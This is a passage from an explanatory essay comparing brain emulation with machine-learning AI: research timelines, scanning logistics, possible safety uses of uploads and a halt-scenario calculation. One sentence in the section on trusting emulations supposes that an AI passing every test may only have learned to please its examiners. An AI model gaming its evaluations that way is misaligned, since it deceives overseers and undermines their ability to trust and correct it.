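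The other survey covers biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope that someone can revive them later. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 people who work in the field, and 22 responded. On average, respondents gave a 62 percent probability that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier, compared with 53 percent for repair by molecular machines and 23 percent for more conventional cell repair. Fourteen of the 22 expected emulation to be the first revival method available. The respondents have professional reasons to be optimistic, and the question about probability set no deadline, so their answers are compatible with AGI arriving a century before emulation.

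### Eon's target for a mouse

Eon Systems has the most ambitious schedule. After its virtual fly appeared in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. Gizmodo called this "an ambitious timeline, to put it mildly", because researchers had needed nine years to map a small part of a mouse's visual system. MIT's McGovern Institute for brain research cites an estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. To meet its schedule, Eon would have to map the brain several times faster than other researchers expect to, or guess most of the wiring.

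The specialists The Transmitter interviewed discussed the fly, but their doubts also apply to the mouse. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network attached to the same virtual body might produce a walking fly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said that a trained system could turn the patterns in even 300 neurons into realistic movement. Bing Wen Brunton, whose team used a worm's connectome to make a fly's body walk, said of the growing number of such models that "there's so much BS out there". The Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed, feared that the publicity could leave a lasting stigma on the field, as a 1989 press conference promising limitless energy did for cold fusion.

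Even if Eon's mouse walked around a virtual cage, the company could settle these doubts only by publishing how it built the model and showing that the real wiring does something shuffled wiring can't.

### What AI can do without brain scans

While researchers work toward emulating a fly, AI developers have built systems that do a good deal of human intellectual work. Language models drafted most of the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude also wrote most of the appendices to the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, which include estimates of the work needed to scan a human brain.

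People still supervised this work. The RAND researchers directed the models, checked facts and revised the text, and the memo's author supplied the ideas.

Sarma and colleagues also report that models often reach top scores on a leading test within two years of its release. Those scores can overstate the models' abilities, because material from widely used tests has appeared in their training data.

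The human brain works, so a faithful emulation of it should too, but that doesn't mean anyone can build one. Advocates could once call emulation the surest route to AGI because nobody knew whether any design for an AI would work. Machine learning has since produced systems that do much of what an AGI would have to do, while nobody has yet fully emulated even a worm. Someone choosing emulation today would need a strong reason to expect that getting from a partial emulation of a fly to an emulation of a human will be easier than closing the remaining gaps in other AI.

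Emulation could still be a fallback. If machine learning stalled for decades, say because people always had to check the models' work, the human brain would still show that a more reliable general intelligence is possible. Emulation might also catch up if it received far more money. The 2026 memo's guess is that the field receives tens of millions of dollars a year at most, while AI receives hundreds of billions. Its author thinks comparable funding would bring emulation forward considerably but doesn't expect anyone to provide it before AGI.

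### How soon AI could deliver an emulation

If AGI comes first, it might build emulations itself. In the memo's scenario, superintelligent AI exists tomorrow and its owners want a human emulation as soon as possible. Tracing neurons and correcting errors would then cost almost nothing. Three kinds of physical work would still take time, and they would mostly happen one after another.

1. **Finding out how neurons change.** An emulation that learns needs plasticity rules for each type of neuron. To find them, a laboratory would grow neurons, stimulate them, and destroy them to measure their molecules. Neurons take one to three months to mature before such an experiment can begin.
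2. **Testing on mice.** Because nobody can scan the same brain twice, the team would want to emulate at least one mouse first, and probably many. Even if each attempt took only two months, this would add several months.
3. **Scanning the human brain.** Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimeter each, then embed, swell, stain and image every block. The chemistry takes at least several weeks, however many people or robots do it. Imaging goes faster with more machines. With 16,000 microscopes it would take a year, which gives each block about five days under a microscope, and finishing in three months would take four times as many.

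According to the memo, the steps would take about six months in total if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is more realistic. A superintelligent AI might shorten the first step by simulating the molecules inside neurons instead of growing cells. With present methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but better algorithms could change that.

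The author doubts that AI would find a way to avoid the destructive scan. Magnetic resonance imaging of living brains is thousands of times too coarse, and light microscopes that can pick out single cells reach only about a millimeter deep. A scan would also have to get petabytes of data out of the skull, and no known physical channel could carry that much without damaging the tissue.

Testing causes another delay, which is harder to shorten. Checking whether an emulated person stays sane and keeps learning normally for a year requires running the emulation for a simulated year. At five times human speed, which is optimistic for current hardware, that takes about ten weeks, and any fault means starting again.

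Schons doubts that AI would help this much. He describes a long chain of steps, any of which can fail, and much of the work depends on skills that people learn over years in a laboratory. But he is discussing the kind of AI progress his readers can already see, while the memo assumes much more powerful AI with almost unlimited resources. The memo's year is best read as a minimum. If it is even roughly right, AGI is more likely to lead to emulation than to come from it.

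### Whether emulations would still be useful

Some uses of emulation don't depend on whether it arrives before other AI. The Allen Institute hopes to test drugs and study diseases such as Alzheimer's on emulated brains. Someone who wants to be revived after death would not accept other AI as a substitute. Other proposals concern the dangerous period when people first build AI more capable than themselves, and to be useful then, emulations would have to offer something that other AI could not.

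Eon Systems (2026) says an upload could run faster than real time, keep up with AI and preserve its owner's "values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of Eon's claims, quotes the company's aim as emulation "so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence". Schons began studying emulation with a similar hope, that it would reduce the risks from AI, but says he is less certain now because AI is developing so fast.

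One proposal is to copy a few people whose judgment others trust, and run the copies at high speed to oversee AI or do safety research. The memo argues that the copies would arrive too late, cost far more than living experts and work only a few times faster. Eon argues that uploads would be fast because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but a chip that simulates millions of neurons loses nearly all of that advantage.

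The copies might not deserve the trust either. If the rules for how synapses change were slightly wrong, according to the memo, an emulation's learning, emotions and personality would probably drift, as a person's do after long use of a drug. In a worse case, the emulation would be "effectively drunk or insane". The memo adds that developers can examine and test language models much more thoroughly than a human mind.

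Supporters can answer that developers could also examine an emulation thoroughly, by reading every neuron and putting copies through thousands of test situations. Developers would also have decades of evidence about how the original person behaved, whereas an AI that has passed every test may still have learned to please its examiners. This is a good reason to involve a trusted person, but living people can already do that job cheaply. An emulation adds something only if the work needs more of one person's time than that person has.

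**A human starting point for superintelligence.** A more ambitious plan is to improve an upload step by step until it is superintelligent, in the hope that it keeps its human values. One objection in the memo is that everyone else would have to stop improving other AI in the meantime. Another is that small chemical changes already alter people's characters, and making someone much smarter would be a far larger change.

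The best case for the plan is that its builders would start with a mind that already cares about other people, whereas the builders of an artificial mind have to create that concern. Those starting from a person could also keep an unaltered copy of that person to judge each change before they made the next. This safeguard would work for small improvements but weaken as the altered mind grew more different, because the copy would eventually be judging a mind it could not understand.

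Researchers might instead study an emulation to learn what humans value, and then give those values to other AI. This would take far fewer emulations, though one person's values might not be representative. According to the memo, language models have already learned a great deal about human values from what people have written, and researchers can question living people without a fatal brain scan. Neuroscientists might also learn how the brain's reward circuits work long before anyone finishes an emulation.

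Still, what people write is an imperfect guide to what they do. Language-model copies of a thousand Americans did no better than guessing the average at predicting how those people would play games for money. An emulation would actually make the choice, and researchers could repeat it under many conditions. Many supporters care most about what a person would come to value after years of careful thought. To show that, an emulation would have to change over the years as the real person would, and scientists understand this part of the brain's behavior least.

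### If governments halted other AI

Most of the memo's objections assume that better and cheaper AI is available. The memo concedes that the case for emulations would be strongest if governments recognized the danger and agreed to stop developing more advanced AI. Emulations would then compete mainly with living people and existing systems, and there would be time to improve an upload slowly.

The memo estimates what research done now would contribute in that case. Suppose an agreed halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and earlier research saves Δ months. The research matters only if the halt would have collapsed during those saved months, and the probability of that is about

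hΔe^(−hT)

This is highest when the halt lasts, on average, exactly as long as the emulations take to build, so that h = 1/T. A longer halt would probably have given the builders enough time anyway, and a shorter one would probably have collapsed before they finished. The memo sets T at 12 months and estimates that $100 million of research now would save 0.3 months, because advanced AI would soon redo most of the work:

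0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 percent

The author reduces this to 0.3 percent because the halt is unlikely to have the ideal length. He gives only a 1 percent chance that the world agrees to a halt and that emulations prove useful during it. If having emulations in time cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the $100 million would reduce the overall risk by about three in a million.

This calculation assumes that AGI already exists when the halt begins and that governments let it build emulations. But a halt strict enough to keep emulations from being outclassed might well forbid the AI that could build them in a year. If governments acted before anyone had AGI, human researchers would have to do the work, and T might be 20 years. A research program that saved two of those years could raise the chance of having emulations in time by up to 3.7 percentage points, about four times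 the memo's best case. The gain would be that large only if the halt lasted about 20 years on average.
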